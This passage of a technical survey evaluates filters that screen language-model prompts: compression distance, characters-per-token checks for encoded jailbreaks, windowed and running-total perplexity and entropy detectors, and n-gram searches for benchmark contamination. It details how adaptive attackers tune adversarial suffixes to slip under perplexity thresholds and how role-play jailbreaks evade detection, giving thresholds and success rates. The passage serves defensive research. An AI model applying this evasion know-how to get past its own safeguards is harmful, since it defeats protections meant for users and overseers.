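A likely explanation is that NCD depends on how much one text helps to compress the other, and a good compressor doesn't necessarily make good use of the first text. A language model already predicts ordinary English well, so the first text may add little. Two unrelated texts joined together are also unlike most of the model's training data. Within a single compressor, a higher compression level helps a little. When Hurwitz and colleagues raised zstandard's level from 3 to 15, accuracy improved in 82 of 110 configurations, and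 the average gain across all 110 was 1.6 percentage points. An operator therefore has to choose a compressor by testing it on labelled examples of the task.

### Machine-written text, spam and malware

Compressors can also help detect text written by language models. Thinkst's *Meet ZipPy, a fast AI LLM text detector* (2023) introduced a research tool that compresses a body of text from ChatGPT, Bard and other chatbots, then compresses it again with a sample appended. ZipPy labels the sample as machine-written if the compression ratio improves and as human-written if it worsens. The score is the difference between the two ratios, and a score near zero is inconclusive.

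Thinkst's *ZipPy* measures similarity to its reference text, so anything unlike that text tends to look human. According to its documentation, it gives poor results on languages other than English, computer code and English that is not clear prose, and many fictional names also make a sample less similar to the reference. If an operator instead used ordinary English prompts as the reference and flagged whatever compressed badly, these unusual inputs would cause false alarms. ZipPy's own reference also needs updating, since chatbots released after 2023 may write differently from those that produced it.

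In *Tiny, Hardware-Independent, Compression-based Classification*, Meyers, MacSween and colleagues (2026) tested normalised compression distance (NCD) on spam text messages, tweets from suspected bots, and records of malicious software and network attacks. Classifiers that used NCD were at least as accurate as those that used simpler distances, such as the number of single-character edits that turn one text into another. But Meyers and colleagues balanced several datasets by removing harmless examples, and tested each classifier on only 200 examples. Accuracy on such a small, balanced sample does not give a reliable false-positive rate for ordinary traffic, where malicious items are rare.

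Compressors have a clearer advantage on malware. With five labelled examples per class of Android app, the best compression-based classifier in the survey by Hurwitz and colleagues was right 70.2% of the time, against 43.6% for the best conventional one. With the full collection, the figures were 93.6% and 85.2%. Compressors suit programs, which are long sequences of bytes with no obvious words to count, because they find repeated sequences of any length by themselves. Prompts are much shorter and consist of words that other classifiers can count directly.

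### Missing tests on adversarial suffixes

There seem to be no published tests of compressors as detectors of adversarial suffixes. None of the 19 earlier studies tabulated in Hurwitz and colleagues' survey deals with such suffixes. The closest work is *Crabs* (2024), on denial-of-service prompts, which are meant to exhaust a model's computing resources. *Crabs* used normalised compression distance (NCD) with gzip to measure how similar these prompts were to each other, with ten trials for each type of attack, and took 300 questions from three benchmarks as typical requests. This measures repetition across a set of long prompts, whereas a suffix filter has to recognise a single short string that is probably new.

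The results on topics, spam and malware do not establish a detection rate for suffixes found by automated search. Texts on the same topic share words, and related malware shares code, but two such suffixes may have no string in common. Measuring that rate would require a direct test that also measures the false-positive rate on ordinary prompts of similar length.

The compression ratio depends on prompt length because gzip adds a fixed 18 bytes to every file. This overhead is 30% of the size of a 60-character prompt but only 0.3% of a 6,000-character one, so a threshold on the ratio would flag many prompts just for being short. The extra-bytes score avoids this problem because it subtracts one compressed size from another, which cancels the overhead.

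NCD also gives unreliable distances for very short strings. Meyers and colleagues found that gzip gives "A" a distance of 0.05 from itself, when it should be 0. The distance from "AAAA" to itself is −0.04, because eight As compress to a slightly smaller file than four. The distance also depends on the order of the texts. It is 0.13 for "AA" followed by "BAA", and 0.04 for the reverse order. Meyers and colleagues suggest returning 0 for identical texts and either fixing the order of each pair or averaging the distances for both orders. These changes make the distances consistent, but a short text still gives the compressor very little data.

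### Characters per token

A tokeniser does not have this difficulty with short texts, because its dictionary is complete before the prompt arrives. Most language models use byte-pair encoding, which starts with single bytes and repeatedly merges the most frequent adjacent pair in a large body of text until the vocabulary reaches a chosen size. Common words end up as single tokens, while rare strings are split into short pieces. Text unlike the tokeniser's training data therefore averages fewer characters per token than ordinary text.

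*Broken-Token* (Zychlinski and Kainan, 2025) uses this average to detect encoded prompts. An attacker may write a harmful request in a cipher that the chat model can read but a guard model cannot. In the paper's example, a 613-character passage takes 128 tokens in plain English (4.8 characters per token) and 294 after a Caesar cipher (2.1 characters per token). The GPT-4o tokeniser used here has about 200,000 tokens, so identifying one takes about 17.6 bits. At that rate, the plain passage would need about 282 bytes and the cipher about 647, which is more than the original text. gzip would compress both versions to about the same size.

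Zychlinski and Kainan took about 20,000 English prompts from seven public collections and encoded each one in five ways: as binary digits, in Base64 (which writes data as letters and digits), with a Caesar cipher, backwards, and in leetspeak (which replaces some letters with similar-looking digits). They then looked for the best characters-per-token threshold for each of four tokenisers and flagged any prompt that fell below it.

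| Tokeniser | Threshold (characters per token) | Accuracy on Base64 | Accuracy on reversed text | Highest possible false-positive rate |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Llama 3.2 | 2.71 | 99.8% | 99.7% | about 0.4% |
| Qwen 3 | 2.69 | 99.6% | 99.4% | about 0.8% |
| GPT-4o | 2.92 | 99.6% | 99.4% | about 0.8% |
| Gemma 3 | 2.81 | 99.4% | 99.1% | about 1.2% |

Zychlinski and Kainan do not report false-positive rates, but their accuracy figures set an upper limit. Each comparison had equal numbers of plain and encoded prompts, so if every error were a false alarm, the false-positive rate would be twice the error rate. The last column gives this limit for Base64. The true rates are probably close to it, because each tokeniser's accuracy was identical on Base64, the Caesar cipher, leetspeak and binary. We would expect this if the filter caught nearly every encoded prompt and flagged the same few plain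 ones each time.

If a service received a million prompts, 1,000 of them encoded, false-positive rates of 0.4% to 1.2% would produce about 4,000 to 12,000 false alarms. Even if the filter caught every encoded prompt, its precision would be between 8% and 20%. These estimates may be optimistic, because Zychlinski and Kainan chose the thresholds and measured accuracy on the same prompts.

The filter works on texts as short as about three tokens. On three small language models, it separated plain from encoded prompts more clearly than perplexity did. This may be because some encodings are easy to predict. In a prompt written as binary digits, for example, each new digit can only be 0 or 1.

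An attacker can also encode only part of a prompt, which raises the average for the whole prompt. Zychlinski and Kainan suggest scoring short windows instead and illustrate this with a five-token window on one mixed prompt. They do not measure how often this would flag harmless text. A 1,000-token prompt contains 996 such windows, and any of them could trigger a false alarm.

Other languages cause false alarms too. Chinese and Arabic have few characters per token even in ordinary writing, so the basic filter misclassifies them as encoded English. Zychlinski and Kainan add a second check with GPT-2's older tokeniser, which often splits a single Chinese character into several tokens. The check decodes each token separately, then divides the total number of decoded characters by the number of characters in the prompt. This ratio is 1 for ordinary English and for all five encodings, but higher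 for Chinese and Arabic. For example, a three-character Chinese greeting becomes six tokens that each decode to at least one character, so its ratio is at least 2.

This check identifies the script but does not show whether Chinese or Arabic text is encoded. Zychlinski and Kainan leave such attacks aside because they found no firm evidence of how well the attacks work. Their accuracy figures come only from English prompts, so an operator whose users write in Swahili or Turkish would need to measure the filter's errors on those languages. The filter detects encoding rather than harmful intent, so a developer who pastes in a harmless Base64 file or an encryption key would probably trigger it.

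The study did not test adversarial suffixes. A GCG search swaps whole tokens, many of which are complete words, so its suffixes do not necessarily have few characters per token.

Semantic jailbreaks are harder still for these methods to detect. A role-play request in plain English has about as many characters per token as other English text and shares many strings with an ordinary reference. A compressor with a collection of known jailbreaks might detect a close copy, but it matches strings, not meanings. Opitz's test on the sentiment of tweets gives some idea of how much that matters, because positive and negative tweets can use much the same vocabulary. With 1,000 labelled examples of each, gzip was right 55.7% of the time, compared with 50% for guessing and 69.2% for the trained word-count classifier.

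## Testing a filter against an attacker who knows about it

Most of the detection rates above come from attacks that were not designed to get past the filter, so they measure how a filter performs when it is first deployed. Once attackers know about the filter, they can search again for attacks that also pass it, and the old detection rate no longer applies. Researchers call someone who does this an adaptive attacker.

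Attackers who adapt to a defence can succeed much more often than those who use a fixed set of attacks. *Defending against Adaptive Prompt Injection Attacks via Reasoning-enabled Task Alignment* (2026) compares defences against prompt injection, in which an attacker hides instructions in a web page or file that an AI agent reads. On a small model, Qwen3-4B, the best fixed attack succeeded 21.7% of the time, averaged over the defences, and the best adaptive attack succeeded 41.8% of the time. Some of the defences that looked strongest against the fixed set let through up to 50% of the adaptive attacks. For this reason, *How Diverse Are Layered Safeguards?* (2026) reports results only for attackers who know which defence they face, and labels the one defence that its budget did not allow it to test this way.

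A perplexity filter can fail in two ways, which need different tests. An attacker may start with an improbable suffix and search for a version that scores just low enough to pass. This takes extra work and may weaken the attack, so a test has to measure how often a prompt both passes the filter and gets a harmful answer. An attacker may also write a semantic jailbreak, which is ordinary text, so the filter has nothing improbable to detect and the attacker doesn't need to know the filter exists.

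### The first adaptive attacks

Jain and colleagues, whose filters caught nearly every GCG suffix, also tried to evade those filters. Using 100 harmful requests, they searched for suffixes that had low perplexity and would make the model comply.

The resulting prompts almost always passed the whole-prompt filter. Only about 20% passed the windowed filter, and these attacks worked no better than sending the harmful request without a suffix. Lowering perplexity further made the prompts less effective than the plain requests.

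A shorter suffix succeeded 52% of the time and passed the windowed filter 32% of the time, compared with 32% and 17% for a suffix of the original length. Jain and colleagues report these rates separately, but an attacker needs the same prompt to do both. The shorter suffix can do both at most 32% of the time, and would do so about 17% of the time if passing and succeeding were unrelated.

Jain and colleagues attributed the filter's resilience to the difficulty of searching over text. An attacker can change every pixel of an image slightly, which leaves room to satisfy two goals at once. In text, the attacker can only swap one token for another, and most swaps that help with one goal hurt the other. Jain and colleagues claimed only that the windowed filter held up against the search methods available in 2023. Researchers had already broken many detectors for manipulated images, including some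 whose inner workings the attacker could not see.

### A stronger attack on a looser filter

In *An Interpretable N-gram Perplexity Threat Model for Large Language Model Jailbreaks*, Boreiko, Panfilov and colleagues (2025) concluded instead that an adaptive attacker can pass a perplexity filter while losing little of the attack's strength.

Boreiko and colleagues built their filter on a frequency model instead of a neural network, so it runs without a GPU. They made the model by counting pairs of adjacent tokens in a trillion tokens of web pages, books, scientific papers, forum posts and code. The filter computes perplexity over windows of eight tokens and blocks a prompt if any window scores 38,276 or more. They chose this threshold to let through 99.9% of windows of real text. On a separate collection of everyday instructions, the filter blocked 0.1% of prompts. Counting longer sequences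 made the filter worse, because many ordinary sequences of three or more tokens are missing even from a very large body of text.

A threshold this high lets some odd text through. If an ordinary pair has a probability of 1 in 100 and a very rare pair 1 in a billion, a window with six ordinary pairs and one rare pair has a perplexity of 1,000 (the seventh root of 10²¹) and passes. Replacing an ordinary pair with a second rare one raises the perplexity to 10,000, which also passes. A third rare pair raises it to 100,000, and the filter blocks the prompt.

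Boreiko and colleagues tested the filter against five attack methods, using 300 harmful requests and ten open chat models. GCG and PRS (a random-search method) usually produce gibberish. The other three, PAIR, BEAST and AutoDAN, aim for readable text. This AutoDAN is a different method from the one described earlier. The table gives the average attack success rate over the ten models.

| Attack | No filter | Filter, attacker unaware of it | Filter, adaptive attacker |
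|---|---|---|---|
| PRS | 89% | 0% | 82% |
| GCG | 28% | about 1% | 24% |
| AutoDAN | 22% | 16% | 19% |
| PAIR | 13% | 13% | 13% |
| BEAST | 10% | 9% | 10% |

The figure of about 1% for GCG is the mean of the ten individual model results, none of which is above 3%. The paper reports an average of 9%, which does not match those results.

PRS remained by far the most effective attack when its users took the filter into account. Someone who had tested only unaware attackers would have missed this and concluded that the filter eliminates PRS and GCG, leaving AutoDAN as the main threat. The filter's effect also varied between models. It cut adaptive PRS's success rate from 82% to 63% on the 7-billion-parameter Llama 2, but only from 97% to 96% on Llama 3.1.

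Adapted suffixes could pass the filter without becoming fluent. On Llama 2, the median perplexity of PRS suffixes under the token-pair model fell from about 12 million to 36,045, just below the threshold, and the suffixes went from containing many pairs that never occur in the trillion tokens to containing very few. Their median perplexity under Llama 2 itself was still 56,338, so a windowed filter using Llama 2's probabilities, for which Boreiko and colleagues set a threshold of 5,000, would probably have caught most of them. An attacker who has prepared for one filter may therefore fail against another, as long as the operator keeps the second one secret.

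### Why the two studies disagree

Boreiko and colleagues blame the earlier result on weak attacks, which they say created a false sense of security. Their results partly support this, since PRS, which Jain and colleagues did not try, is much stronger than GCG. But the adaptive version of GCG also kept most of its strength, falling only from 28% to 24%, so the choice of attack cannot be the whole explanation.

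The thresholds were very different too. The windowed filter in the 2023 tests flagged 8.9% of ordinary prompts, whereas the token-pair filter flagged 0.1%. A filter that flags so little ordinary text also lets an attacker use a much wider range of prompts without being flagged.

Boreiko and colleagues measured this effect with 50 of the harmful requests on Llama 2. PRS succeeded 90% of the time without a filter and 62% of the time with the usual threshold. With a stricter threshold that let through only 95% of real text, it succeeded no more than about 25% of the time. A strict filter can therefore limit even a strong adaptive attacker, at least on this model.

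A stricter threshold with a false-alarm rate of 5% would reject about 50,000 of every million harmless prompts. The rate for whole prompts could be higher, because the threshold applies to each window of eight tokens and a 30-token prompt contains 23 overlapping windows. Boreiko and colleagues accept that users might not tolerate this many rejections. The usual threshold's rate of 0.1% is for mostly English text, and the filter rejects far more requests in some other languages.

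An operator has to choose between a loose filter that an adaptive attacker can pass and a strict one that blocks many ordinary users. Published detection rates obscure this choice when the attackers tested didn't know about the filter, because even a very loose threshold catches gibberish that wasn't adapted to evade it.

### Extra work for the attacker

A filter can also increase the computation an attack needs without lowering its success rate. Boreiko and colleagues compared their token-pair filter with a windowed filter that uses Llama 2's own probabilities, again with PRS and 50 requests. They set both filters to let through 99.9% of ordinary prompts. The times in the table assume a GPU that sustains 100 trillion operations per second.

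| Filter | Attack success rate | Median computing operations per attack | Approximate time |
|---|---|---|---|
| None | 90% | 3.4 × 10¹⁶ | 6 minutes |
| Token-pair perplexity | 62% | 5.2 × 10¹⁶ | 9 minutes |
| Windowed perplexity from Llama 2 | 62% | 2.3 × 10¹⁷ | 39 minutes |

The two filters reduced the attack's success rate equally, but getting past the Llama 2 filter took about 4.5 times as much computation as getting past the token-pair filter. The attacker has to run a language model to check each candidate against the Llama 2 filter, but the token-pair filter needs only a look-up. The prompts that passed the windowed Llama 2 filter also passed a filter based on the perplexity of the whole prompt.

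Boreiko and colleagues argue that the extra computation needed to attack the Llama 2 filter should not count as robustness. If a researcher stopped every attack after 10¹⁷ operations, the median attack on the token-pair filter would finish in time but the median attack on the Llama 2 filter would not. The Llama 2 filter would then look much safer, even though an attacker who can run more operations succeeds equally often against both.

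Jain and colleagues take the opposite view, that a defence is valuable if it greatly increases the computing an attack needs. Real attackers have limited budgets, and searching for an adversarial suffix already takes 100,000 to a million times as much computing as attacking an image classifier. The UK government's AI Security Institute (AISI), which tests the safeguards of leading AI companies, also measures the effort an attack takes. According to AISI's *Frontier AI Trends Report*, its testers found universal jailbreaks, which work across many kinds of harmful request, in every system they tested. But the expert time they needed to find one for biological misuse rose 40-fold between two models released six months apart.

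Whether making attacks harder protects anyone depends on how much work it adds and how often the attacker has to repeat that work. A 40-fold increase in expert time could put an attack out of reach for many people, since few have the skills and those who do have limited time. An extra half-hour on a single GPU would deter hardly anyone. Attackers may also need to do the work only once, because people can share a working prompt. Boreiko and colleagues point out that their measure counts a jailbreak copied from a list as taking no work, though they expect developers to block published prompts fairly soon. They also found that suffixes developed on Llama 2 often worked on much larger models, including GPT-4o, so an attacker could do the compute-heavy search on a small model.

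Perplexity filters therefore have a real but modest benefit in forcing attackers to spend extra effort, and researchers should report that effort separately from the success rate. Readers cannot tell from a single success rate, measured at a fixed level of effort, whether the filter stopped the attack or only slowed it down.

### Jailbreaks that were never improbable

A semantic jailbreak takes no extra effort to disguise, because it already reads like ordinary text. In an August 2026 audit, Pratap and colleagues ran 100 such prompts against six open models with 14 to 35 billion parameters. They collected the prompts from more than 40 public sources, including Reddit, GitHub and Discord. Most of the prompts relied on role-play, invented characters or hypothetical scenarios.

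Scoring every prompt for every model at five thresholds produced 3,000 records. The perplexity detector flagged none of them, including the 346 that were successful jailbreaks.

The number of records makes the evidence look stronger than it is, because they cover only 100 distinct prompts, each counted 30 times. Zero detections in 100 independent prompts is compatible with a true detection rate of up to about 3%. The 346 successes also include repeats across the five thresholds and average about 69 per threshold. About 315 of them came from just two models, Granite 4.1 and Phi-4. The other four models had refused every prompt with no defence in place.

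Pratap and colleagues also used a nonstandard perplexity filter, based on token ratios over a ten-token window with thresholds from 2 to 10, so their result is little evidence of how any particular perplexity threshold would perform. They add that a token-ratio rule filtered another 803 records although no score exceeded the threshold, which is hard to reconcile with a detector that never flagged anything. They describe the jailbreaks as having perplexities at or below those of harmless prompts, but their main text gives no perplexity values for either group.

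They call a jailbreak semantic only if its perplexity is in the ordinary range and it stays harmful whichever short part is removed. A perplexity filter has to miss almost any prompt that meets the first condition, so the result follows partly from the definition. The useful finding is that such prompts are easy to find in public sources and still work on some recent models.

Pratap and colleagues assumed that the attackers did not know about the defence, and the filter still failed. Attackers who knew about it could have done at least as well, because they could have used the same prompts. If the filter had passed, the assumption would have been a serious weakness in the evidence.

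### A running total instead of a window

Alshaalan and Rodrigues designed their running total, introduced earlier as an alternative to windows, to catch suffixes that are slightly unusual throughout but never very improbable. Its signal is the entropy of the model's prediction at each token. If the model gives the possible next tokens the probabilities p₁, p₂ and so on, the entropy is

H = −( p₁ × log p₁ + p₂ × log p₂ + … ).

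With base-2 logarithms, the entropy is 0 if the model assigns all the probability to one next token and 3 bits if it divides the probability equally among eight. Unlike perplexity, entropy does not depend on which token comes next.

The detector then works in four steps.

1. It computes the entropy at every token of the system prompt, which is the same for all users. The median of these values, m, is the baseline. The spread, s, is 1.4826 times the median distance from m. Medians keep a few unusual tokens from distorting the baseline.
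2. For each token t of the user's message, it computes how far the entropy Hₜ lies above or below the baseline: Zₜ = (Hₜ − m) / s.
3. It adds each value to a running total that cannot fall below zero: Wₜ = max(0, Wₜ₋₁ + Zₜ − k), with W₀ = 0. The constant k makes the detector less sensitive when it is positive. In the main tests it was 0.
4. It raises an alarm when Wₜ reaches a threshold h. The token after the last zero is its estimate of where the suffix starts.

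A made-up message of ten tokens shows the effect. The first five tokens are an ordinary request with one surprising word, and the last five are a suffix.

| Token | 1 | 2 | 3 | 4 | 5 | 6 | 7 | 8 | 9 | 10 |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Zₜ | 0.4 | −0.6 | 2.0 | −1.2 | −0.9 | 0.8 | 0.9 | 0.7 | 1.0 | 0.6 |
| Wₜ | 0.4 | 0 | 2.0 | 0.8 | 0 | 0.8 | 1.7 | 2.4 | 3.4 | 4.0 |

With a threshold of 3, the detector raises an alarm at token 9 and correctly places the start of the suffix at token 6. A detector based on the highest single value would have flagged token 3, which is harmless.

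Real thresholds are higher. Alshaalan and Rodrigues use 43.9 in an example for Llama 2. If each token added half a unit, the total would take 88 tokens to reach that threshold. The detector therefore needs either a long suffix or a large rise in entropy.

### How well the running total works

The table shows each model's results on the perplexity-matched prompts, where whole-prompt perplexity is no better than guessing. It compares the running total with whichever window size had the highest F1.

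| Model | Whole-prompt perplexity, AUROC | Best window, F1 / AUROC | Running total, F1 / AUROC |
|---|---|---|---|
| Llama 2, 7B | 0.46 | 0.74 / 0.77 | 0.82 / 0.88 |
| Llama 2, 13B | 0.49 | 0.74 / 0.78 | 0.80 / 0.87 |
| Vicuna, 7B | 0.50 | 0.77 / 0.85 | 0.77 / 0.82 |
| Vicuna, 13B | 0.51 | 0.77 / 0.84 | 0.80 / 0.85 |
| Qwen2.5, 7B | 0.51 | 0.83 / 0.91 | 0.85 / 0.91 |
| Qwen2.5, 14B | 0.50 | 0.80 / 0.85 | 0.85 / 0.91 |

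The running total's F1 ranges from 0.77 to 0.85, but on several models its lead over the best window is smaller than the variation between test rounds. On the larger Vicuna model, for example, the running total had an F1 of 0.80, with a standard deviation of 0.11 across five rounds.

Most of the gain comes from the running total rather than from entropy. On the smaller Llama 2, replacing a single-token threshold with a running total raised F1 by 0.12 with entropy and by 0.14 with negative log-probability. Alshaalan and Rodrigues kept entropy, the weaker signal, because the system prompt provides a natural baseline for entropy but not for log-probability. An operator who already computes perplexity could get most of the benefit by combining the per-token values into a running total.

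The detector was also better at locating the suffix. Of the prompts it flagged on the smaller Llama 2, 79.6% were attacks with every alarm inside the suffix, and the rest were harmless prompts. For windowed filters, that share was at most 46%.

Alshaalan and Rodrigues repeated the comparison with unusual harmless prompts, whose perplexities were about three times those of the fluent attacks. The running total's average F1 over the six models stayed at about 0.82, while the best window's fell from 0.77 to 0.74. They chose new thresholds for each set of prompts, so the result does not show that a threshold set on one kind of traffic will work on another.

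Performance also depends on k. On the larger Vicuna model, F1 was 0.86 with k at −0.5, 0.80 at 0 and 0.70 at 0.5, which is below the best window's score. An operator would have to tune both k and the threshold for each model.

These F1 scores don't mean the detector is ready to block prompts by itself. In a separate test on the smaller Llama 2, with 724 attacks and 790 harmless prompts, it caught 84% of the attacks but also flagged 29% of the harmless prompts. If one prompt in 1,000 were an attack, only about one in 350 flagged prompts would be an attack. The detector is more useful for deciding which prompts a guard model should check, a use that Alshaalan and Rodrigues also tested.

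### Attacks that the running total does not cover

None of the attacks in these tests was designed to keep the running total low, although some of the GCG suffixes were designed to fool Llama Guard, a guard model, and the more fluent methods are meant to produce text with low perplexity. Alshaalan and Rodrigues acknowledge that attackers may look for suffixes that raise entropy as little as possible. Their results should therefore be compared with those Boreiko and colleagues report for attackers who didn't take the filter into account. In those tests, the success rate of PRS rose from 0% to 82% once the attacker did so. The running total may be harder to get past, but only a test with an adaptive attacker could show that.

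The detector is also limited to suffixes. Alshaalan and Rodrigues leave attacks at the start of a prompt, and instructions hidden in retrieved documents, to future work. The detector probably won't catch semantic jailbreaks either, because it relies on the observation that ordinary requests, including harmful ones, have entropies similar to those of the system prompt, and that only the suffix differs. A role-play written in plain English has no such suffix, so there may be no lasting change in entropy to detect.

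Pratap and colleagues used the same kind of running total on a different signal, the apparent harmfulness of each turn in a conversation. The attackers split a harmful goal into four messages that each looked harmless, so each one added little to the total. Of 6,000 conversations, 2,526 ended in a successful jailbreak, and the monitor flagged 306 of those, or 12%. It flagged 15% of the conversations in which the jailbreak failed.

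## Searching training data for benchmark questions

Test questions mostly enter training data by accident. A blog quotes a question as an example, a quiz site copies part of a benchmark, or a developer trains on a public dataset that includes test questions. N-gram matching is well suited to finding such copies because, unlike attackers' prompts, they usually haven't been reworded to get past a filter. Developers use it before training to remove the copies, and after training to decide how much to trust a benchmark score.

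### How a search works

Most searches follow the same steps.

1. Normalise the text. The program converts everything to lower case and removes punctuation, so that a copy with different formatting still matches. Some tools skip this step.
2. Cut each test question into overlapping n-grams. A question of 52 words contains 45 8-grams, which start at words 1 to 45.
3. Store the n-grams in an index that shows which question each one came from.
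4. Go through the training documents and look up every n-gram in the index.
5. Extend each match one token at a time until the two texts differ, so that a copied paragraph counts as one long match instead of dozens of short ones.
6. Calculate how much of the question matched and compare the result with a threshold.
7. Remove the matching documents or, if the model has already been trained, report which questions are affected.

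A researcher can also index the training data instead of the benchmark, then look up the questions there. In *INFINI-GRAM MINI*, Xu, Liu and colleagues (2025) built such an index for 46 terabytes of web text, compressed to 44% of the text's size. This took 50 days on one server with 128 virtual processors, and would take about 19 hours on 75 such servers. Indexing the benchmark takes less work for a single search, but indexing the training data is worthwhile when new benchmarks keep appearing, because each one then needs only look-ups.

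Xu and colleagues take every 50-character string in a question that starts at the beginning of a word, and calculate

η = (number of these strings that occur in the training data) / (number of these strings).

They call a question clean if η is below 20%, dirty if it is at least 80%, and suspicious otherwise. If a question has 40 such strings and 30 of them occur in the data, η is 75% and the question is suspicious, whereas 32 matches would bring η to 80% and make it dirty.

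In DCLM-baseline, a 17-terabyte collection of web text for training language models, 27.7% of sampled questions from MMLU, a widely used multiple-choice benchmark covering 57 subjects, were dirty. So were 32.6% of the science questions from ARC-Challenge, but none from GPQA, a newer set of graduate-level questions. Xu and colleagues had a language model classify the dirty questions. It found that 82.6% appeared with their correct answers exactly as in the benchmark, and 10.9% appeared without the answer. About 1% were false positives, typically very short questions such as "Where do you buy vegetables?", which also occurs in an unrelated dialogue.

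The results depend heavily on which data the researcher searches. For GSM8K, a set of school-level maths problems, 5.5% of questions were dirty in one web crawl from early 2025 and 0.8% in the next.

### Published matching rules

Developers have never settled on a common rule. *Rethinking Benchmark and Contamination for Language Models with Rephrased Samples* (Yang, Chiang and colleagues, 2023) and *Evaluation data contamination in LLMs* (Singh, Kocyigit and colleagues, 2024) describe the older rules in the table. *Soft Contamination Means Benchmarks Test Shallow Generalization* (Spiesberger, Vazquez and colleagues, 2026) lists the more recent ones.

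| Model | What counts as a match |
|---|---|
| GPT-3 | A shared sequence of 13 words, or as few as 8 for some benchmarks |
| GPT-4 | Any of three random 50-character strings from the question |
| PaLM | More than 70% of the question's 8-grams |
| Llama 2 | A share of the question's tokens, counting runs of at least 10 with up to four mismatches |
| DeepSeek-R1 | A shared 10-gram |
| Claude Opus 4.5 | Exact and partial copies, and shared 20-grams |

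Fifty characters of English is about eight or nine words, so the GPT-4 rule counts matches shorter than 13 words. However, it tests only three strings per question, so if a document copies half of a question, all three may come from the other half.

A rule that needs only one match can also flag questions that merely share standard wording. In an example from Yang and colleagues, a 10-gram rule treats two different algebra questions as duplicates because they have the same four answer options ("True, True", "False, False" and so on). They also tested this rule on 100 exact copies of US history questions and 100 random pairs of questions, where its F1 was 0.816. If it caught all the copies, it must also have flagged about 45 of the random pairs.

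### A copied question and its paraphrase

One GSM8K problem, about a woman named Janet who sells duck eggs, includes the words "She eats three for breakfast every morning and bakes muffins for her friends". In a version Yang and colleagues produced with a language model, Janet "consumes three of them for her morning meal" and uses four eggs "to bake muffins for her friends". The numbers, the calculation and the answer are the same.

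The original question has 52 words, so it contains 45 8-grams and 40 13-grams. The table shows how many of them remain in four versions of the question.

| Version in the training data | Shared 8-grams | Shared 13-grams |
|---|---|---|
| Exact copy | 45 (100%) | 40 (100%) |
| Copy with one word changed near the middle | 37 (82%) | 27 (68%) |
| Copy with every eighth word changed | 0 | 0 |
| Paraphrase | 0 | 0 |

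Any of the published rules would catch the exact copy. If one word is changed, a rule that requires 80% of the n-grams to match would still catch the question using 8-grams but miss it using 13-grams. Changing every eighth word, six words in all, leaves no 8-gram intact. The paraphrase shares at most four consecutive words with the original, as in "muffins for her friends" and "at the farmers' market". A rule based on 4-grams would match these phrases, but it would also flag many unrelated documents that contain similarly common phrases.

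### How long the n-grams should be

Singh and colleagues propose choosing between rules by their effect on scores. Their method, ConTAM, assumes that a useful rule flags questions on which the model had an unfair advantage. It measures the estimated performance gain, which is the model's accuracy on the whole benchmark minus its accuracy on the questions the rule did not flag.

Suppose a model answers 70 of 100 questions correctly, and a rule flags 40 of the 100 as contaminated. The model got 34 of the flagged questions right and 36 of the other 60, which is 60%. The estimated gain from contamination is 70% − 60%, or 10 percentage points. A weaker rule that missed many contaminated questions would leave them in the "clean" group, which would raise that group's accuracy and make the gain look smaller.

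Small benchmarks make this estimate noisy, so ConTAM divides the gain by its standard error:

z = gain / (σ / √N),

where N is the number of unflagged questions and σ is the standard deviation of the scores on the whole benchmark. In the example σ is about 0.46 and N is 60, so z is about 1.7, which falls short of the conventional 1.96 for statistical significance. With ten times as many questions and the same percentages, z would be about 5.3. For each model and benchmark, Singh and colleagues choose the threshold with the highest z.

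The ConTAM study tested n-grams of 8, 10, 13 and 20 tokens on 13 benchmarks and seven models from the Llama 1 and Pythia families. On almost every benchmark, n-grams longer than 8 tokens missed questions that raised scores. On PIQA, a set of questions about everyday physical tasks, 67.9% of questions had at least one 8-token match, but only 33.8% had a 10-token match. The largest Llama model also did better on the additional questions found with 8 tokens, so including them increased the estimated gain from contamination. GPT-3's rule required a match of 13 words, or roughly 17 tokens in ordinary English, so it was even stricter than ConTAM's 13-token setting.

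A question's score also depends on how the rule combines matches. Suppose a 50-token question contains three separate 8-token phrases, each found in a different document. The question scores 48% if the rule adds the matches together, but 16% if it counts only the longest. Singh and colleagues favour counting only the longest match because this gives less weight to stock phrases from unrelated sources. Under that rule, 54 of the 91 combinations of model and benchmark showed a significant gain, compared with 33 to 37 under the three other rules.

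The best thresholds for the longest match were low. For the largest Llama model, they were 8% of the question's tokens on MMLU and 11% on GSM8K. One GSM8K question about assembling toys scored 11.5% because a training document contained the phrase "cars and 73 motorcycles". Only the two larger of the four Llama models answered it correctly, which could easily be chance. An 80% cut-off is suitable for finding whole copies, but it ignores fragments like this one, which ConTAM also searches for because they might have helped.

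ConTAM's main weakness is that it relies on correlation. Easy questions tend to use common phrases, so a rule that matches short n-grams may flag questions the model would have answered correctly anyway. Singh and colleagues acknowledge this risk and note that only retraining without the flagged documents could establish the cause. They also did not test n-grams shorter than 8 tokens, so their results support using 8 tokens over 10 but do not show that 8 is the best choice.

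### Decontamination of a large training set in 2026

The K2 Team's *K2-Horizon* (2026) gives the most detailed recent account of searching training data for benchmark questions. It covers six open models from the Institute of Foundation Models in Abu Dhabi. The team published its training data along with the models.

The K2 Team used decon, a tool from the Allen Institute for AI, and raised its n-gram length for questions from 5 tokens to 8. Decon splits each test item into a question, an answer and sometimes a passage, so a document that copies only the question scores lower than one that copies everything. After finding a matching 8-gram, it extends the match as described above. The score gives rare n-grams more weight, and shorter test items require a closer match. The team removed the whole document if it scored 0.85 or higher.

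The contamination rates look very low, at most 0.026% of documents in any dataset and 0.01% or less in 35 of the 37 datasets with any matches. At the time of the report, the team had removed 88,625 documents from 30 datasets and had not finished with two others. Most of the matches were nearly exact copies, and 84.6% came from MMLU and its harder successor, MMLU-Pro.

These rates are shares of documents, so they cannot be compared with the 27.7% that Xu and colleagues found for MMLU, which is a share of questions. A rate of 0.026% means 260 documents per million, which would be enough to expose every question in a small benchmark. A developer who reports only the share of documents therefore reveals little about how much a score may be inflated.

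The team scanned for 208 benchmarks but removed matches only for the 18 it reports results on. Anyone who tests the models on a different benchmark should therefore search the published data for its questions first.

*K2-Horizon* also warns that the search will not find paraphrased or translated questions. This is a serious gap for this training set, which contains about 10 trillion tokens of synthetic text, including rewritten web pages. The set also includes question-and-answer pairs translated into nine languages. If a test question was rewritten or translated in this way, 8-gram matching would probably miss it.

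### Training on reworded and translated questions

Yang and colleagues showed in 2023 that a model can score much higher after training on test questions that matching does not detect. They had a language model rewrite each question and try again whenever a detector still recognised the result. They then trained models on the rewritten questions and tested them on the originals.

| Model | Benchmark | Before | After training on rewritten questions |
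|---|---|---|---|
| Llama 2, 13B | MMLU | 54.8% | 85.9% |
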